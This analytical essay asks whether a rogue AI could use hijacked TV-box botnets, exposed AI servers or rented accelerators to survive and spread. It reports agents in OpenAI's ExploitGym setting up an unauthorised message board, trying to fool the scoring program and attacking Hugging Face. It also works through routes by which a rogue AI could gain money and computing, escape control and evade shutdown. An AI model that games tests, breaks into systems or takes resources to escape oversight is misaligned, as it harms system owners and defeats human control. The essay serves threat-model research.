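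With a hijacked account, a rogue AI could use computing that someone else pays for. Some accounts give access to rented machines, where the AI could run its own weights. Others include a key to a commercial model, so a weak rogue AI could send its hardest questions to a much stronger one. According to the security company Sysdig, criminals already resell hijacked computing time and model access on an underground marketplace, so an AI with some money would not have to steal them itself. But the provider of a commercial model can monitor the requests and cancel the key, and account holders tend to notice a large unexplained bill.

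Exposed AI servers are a newer resource. Many people and companies run open-weight models on their own machines, and some accidentally let anyone on the internet use them. Sysdig reports that researchers have found roughly 175,000 such servers in more than 130 countries running Ollama, a popular program for running these models. Their total computing power is unknown, but a small fraction of them could match a large fleet of TV boxes. Even if only one server in ten had an old gaming card no faster than 200 boxes, those 17,500 cards would match 3.5 million boxes.

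Renting an RTX 4090, a high-end gaming card, costs a median of $0.48 an hour, or about $350 a month. Renting enough time on an H100 to do as much arithmetic as a TV box running at full speed for a month would cost about 7 cents. Most infected PCs have no such gaming card and few are on all the time, but an AI looking for processors would still do far better with a few thousand good PCs than with a million TV boxes.

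### What a botnet's income could rent

An AI could also use household devices to pay for computing elsewhere, by renting out their internet connections. The TV-box botnet GreedyRat earns an estimated $70,000 a month from about 100,000 devices. An H100 at $3.92 an hour costs about $2,860 a month, so that income would rent

$70,000 ÷ $2,860 ≈ 24 H100s.

If they all ran at full speed, the 100,000 boxes could together do about as much arithmetic as 2.5 H100s. Renting out their connections would pay for 24 H100s, or roughly ten times as much computing. Those H100s would also be more useful, because in a data centre they could run two copies of DeepSeek-V3.

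SocksEscort, a proxy service that ran on infected routers until police shut it down in March 2026, is a more extreme example. It took $5.8 million from customers, according to CyberScoop's *Authorities takedown global proxy network SocksEscort*. Investigators at the US tax agency (IRS, 2026) say its sales began in the summer of 2020. If the $5.8 million covers that whole period, the service took in an average of about $85,000 a month. Infosecurity Magazine's *Law Enforcement Dismantles SocksEscort Proxy Network in Operation Lightning* reports that it listed only about 8,000 routers in February 2026.

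| Fleet | Income per month | H100s the income would rent | H100s the devices match in arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocksEscort, 8,000 routers | $85,000 | 30 | 0.004 |
| GreedyRat, if it has 100,000 boxes | $70,000 | 24 | 2.5 |
| GreedyRat, if it has 450,000 boxes | $70,000 | 24 | 11 |
| 2 million boxes at GreedyRat's rates per box | $300,000 to $1.4 million | 105 to 490 | 50 |

Renting provides more computing than the devices do in every row, but the margin varies widely. It is smallest, at about twofold, if GreedyRat has as many devices as one of its accounts suggests, or if two million boxes earn the lower rate. The income figures are gross, but an operator has to pay for servers and give resellers a share, and two million extra connections would push prices down. The estimates of the boxes' arithmetic are also generous, because they assume that every box is always on and running nothing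 else.

The boxes have an advantage only in combined memory speed, where 100,000 of them match about 250 H100s. That advantage matters little when an accelerator processes many requests at once.

Anthropic's test of 15 TV boxes allows a comparison that depends less on theoretical speeds. At 0.39 tokens a second, the group would write about a million tokens a month. Their connections would earn between $2.40 and $10.50 a month, enough to rent an RTX 4090 for 5 to 22 hours. Assuming the card writes 50 tokens a second with a model of similar size, which is within its limits, it would produce 0.9 to 3.9 million tokens in those hours. At the lower income, the card would therefore write about as much as the boxes, even if it handled only one request at a time. It would finish each answer more than 100 times sooner, and handling many requests together would multiply its output.

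An AI could rent out the boxes' connections, spend the money on accelerators and also run small models on the boxes. With GreedyRat's 100,000 devices, the boxes' own processors would add about 10% to the computing it could rent. But the extra load might lead some owners to unplug their boxes, and the AI would then lose the connections as well as the processors.

### METR's earlier analysis of rogue replication

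The main earlier treatment of these questions is METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024). In its scenario, AI agents get free of human control, for example because somebody releases them deliberately or a developer loses control of a model. They then get money and computing power, which they use to run more copies. The copies hide well enough to survive attempts to shut them down, and eventually become numerous enough to do serious harm.

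METR found no decisive barrier to such a population growing to the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers. It didn't think the agents would need honest customers. If they captured 5% of the market in business email compromise, fraud that tricks companies into paying the wrong account, they would make hundreds of millions of dollars a year. METR also thought the authorities would struggle to find all the hidden groups of computers running the agents.

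At current prices, $200 million a year would rent about 5,800 H100s, with over 100 times the computing power of two million TV boxes. That sum is also at least 12 times what the boxes could earn from their internet connections at GreedyRat's best rate. Five per cent of an established criminal market is a large share for a newcomer, and the agents would have to convert stolen bank transfers into a form of payment that a hosting company would accept. But even a tenth of that income would rent more computing power than all two million boxes have.

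METR nevertheless gave the scenario lower priority than other dangers. One good reason is that criminals could do much of the same harm with the same models, and they already have the bank accounts and legal identities that a rogue agent would lack. Another is that a population of rogue agents needs a model that is both very capable and out of its developer's control, and in 2024 no model seemed close to being both.

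That second reason is weaker now. The open-weight models that succeeded in Palisade's replication tests are already beyond any developer's control. Agents have also shown that they may break into other people's systems without being told to. A rogue agent could also turn to the market in stolen AI computing, though criminals use it too.

Surviving shutdown still looks like the hardest part. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) assessed how Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI used AI agents inside their own companies. It concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not have made them robust against being shut down. Those agents ran on their developers' computers, where staff can shut everything down, so the finding does not show how long an open-weight model would last on machines belonging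 to thousands of different people.

### Where AI-driven attacks went in 2026

The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July did not need extra computers. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others, in a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had set up without permission. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

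Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they wanted only to find out how the scoring program worked so that they could fool it. They were also wrong to believe that the program would check how they had reached their answers, since OpenAI apparently hadn't included that check. A TV box would not have helped them learn about the scoring. They already had OpenAI's computing power, and they gained most by pooling what they knew. Their activity wound down after many of their runs ended on 12 July.

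The incident is good evidence that agents will break into servers to reach a goal, but weak evidence about where a rogue AI would go if it had to leave its developer's computers. These agents were trying to pass a test and had no obvious reason to keep running after it ended. METR also had only six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents that it called "often-unreliable" to read the transcripts, so it may have missed some of what happened.

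*Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes an agent, found by the security company Symantec, that was designed to use other people's computing. It looks for AI models that anyone on the internet can reach, then has them plan break-ins while the models' owners pay. Its instructions were to find new targets, steal data and install cryptocurrency-mining software, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human for approval. A mining script that arrived a day later appeared to have been written for camera servers.

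The operators wanted servers to run the AI and apparently saw the computers in cameras as a place to mine a little cryptocurrency. Human operators chose this criminal tool's goals, and a rogue AI might have different ones, but both would want the best available model at the lowest price. Poireault (2026), in *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks*, adds that none of the techniques were new and that the operators also avoided the bans a model's provider might impose. Rob T. Lee had argued that somebody would always have to pay for an AI swarm's computing, but an agent on an exposed server avoids paying without using any household devices.

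But a rogue AI that ran its model on strangers' exposed servers would risk revealing its plans to the people looking for it, because whoever owns the machine that runs a model can potentially read everything the model reads and writes. Symantec caught the agent with a honeypot, a decoy that posed as an unprotected AI service, and the agent's operators sent the decoy their complete instructions. Zenity Labs, another security research group, caught three more operators the same way between March and May 2026, all using its decoys to power hacking tools. Captured TV boxes are safer in this respect, though researchers can buy those too.

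Botnet operators have noticed that AI servers are valuable. In July, QiAnXin XLab's *NadMesh Botnet Analysis* described a new botnet that collects the addresses of exposed AI services and gives them priority over all its other targets. The botnet was still at an early stage, so this is better evidence of what its creators want than of how many servers they have. In June, Sysdig recorded an attacker using an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool.

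Two other botnets used AI in more limited ways. Unit 42, the security company Palo Alto Networks' research team, studied TuxBot v3, which targets household devices and whose developer had a language model write some of its code. The result was about 70% functional. Its basic functions worked, but several others failed, mostly because of the model's mistakes, and the developer had left in a safety disclaimer that the model added. The researchers fixed several of the faults with a few requests to a language model, so a more careful developer could have done the same. AI made TuxBot easier to write, but no AI model runs on the devices it infects.

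ToxNetV2 comes closer to a botnet commanded by an AI. Its controller sends information about the infected machines to GLM-5.2, the model that directed the copying in Anthropic's October test, and turns some of the replies into proposed actions. Joe Security's *ToxNetV2* reports that a human operator has to approve the important ones. The model runs on Nvidia's hosting service, and the ordinary bots do no AI work. Nvidia could therefore cut off the botnet's access to the model by closing an account, although the operator could look for another host because the model's weights are public.

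Part of this pattern comes from how researchers look for attacks. A decoy that imitates an AI server catches only attackers who want AI servers, so it would miss a small model running on a TV box. But analysts have also taken apart the software of many household botnets, and in the known cases that involve AI, such as TuxBot and ToxNetV2, the model runs somewhere else. The public record doesn't show that any criminal has found it worthwhile to run a language model on captured TV boxes.

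### Household devices as a last resort

The argument so far depends on an AI being able to get better computers. Suppose instead that a rogue AI has done enough damage for governments to act together. Hosting companies check every customer, cloud providers lock suspicious accounts, and internet providers cut off exposed AI servers, but most of the TV boxes stay infected. The AI might then survive on those boxes, which defenders had neglected because they were so weak.

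Surviving on household devices could still be useful to a rogue AI. Two million boxes, split into groups of 15, could run about 133,000 copies of a mid-sized model, one per group. If each group wrote a million tokens a month and a task took 50,000, they could attempt about 2.7 million tasks a month. Most might fail, but an AI trying to regain a proper server would need only one success. I think this is the best reason to take household devices seriously, because it applies even if they are poor computers.

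The numbers are optimistic, since a group of 15 boxes in different homes would keep losing boxes, and all the copies would lack the same skills. Even if the group succeeded, the AI would be back on the kind of server defenders had just learned to find.

Those who make this argument also have to explain why the AI would end up on TV boxes rather than PCs. Shutting down data centres would leave home computers running, and a few hundred gaming cards like the RTX 4090 could do as much arithmetic as the whole fleet of two million boxes. PCs have antivirus software, regular updates and owners who notice a noisy fan, so defenders might remove the AI from them faster. But criminals still use other people's processors. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* reports that the market for mining cryptocurrency on stolen computing grew by 20% in 2025. Kaspersky sells protection against such attacks,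 but if its figure is even roughly right, the AI would be hard to remove from PCs and servers too.

A rogue AI would not need a fleet of household devices to preserve an open-weight model, because anyone can download the model again. But a running copy could be lost, along with its goals and whatever it has learned. Keeping a copy would matter much more for a proprietary model whose weights had leaked, but the best such models are far too big for a group of TV boxes to run.

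A model small enough to run on a TV box would not depend on hosting companies, which can refuse to run a model that criminals have altered or that has altered itself. It would, however, be much weaker than a larger model. A model with a billion parameters would also run on almost any PC or on the cheapest rented server, whose provider might never look at what it was running. Household devices would add many more places to hide, and would matter most for work that many weak copies could do separately.

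### What each side has to assume

Household devices such as TV boxes would matter as a fallback only if defenders could close nearly all the better options, in every important country, before they dealt with the devices. This seems unlikely at the moment, since defenders have left about 175,000 AI servers exposed. A model able to run on TV boxes would also have to be capable of something useful, such as finding its way back to better hardware. Qwen 3.6 managed a similar task in a third of Palisade's attempts, but it was not running on TV boxes.

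Sceptics can rely on either of two assumptions. One is that models small enough for household devices will stay too weak to matter. Models that fit on a single device are too weak today, but the assumption becomes riskier each time a small model catches up with a large one. The other is that a rogue AI would always have somewhere better to run. The evidence for this is strong, but it is hardly comforting, because it means that defenders would fail to keep the AI off the world's servers and PCs.

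The value of household devices to a rogue AI therefore depends partly on how well defenders protect everything else. If hosting companies checked their customers properly and owners secured their AI servers, a rogue AI would have fewer places to run, and TV boxes would make up a larger share of those that remained. Defenders would still be much better off, because an AI confined to TV boxes would be slower and less capable than one with a rented H100.
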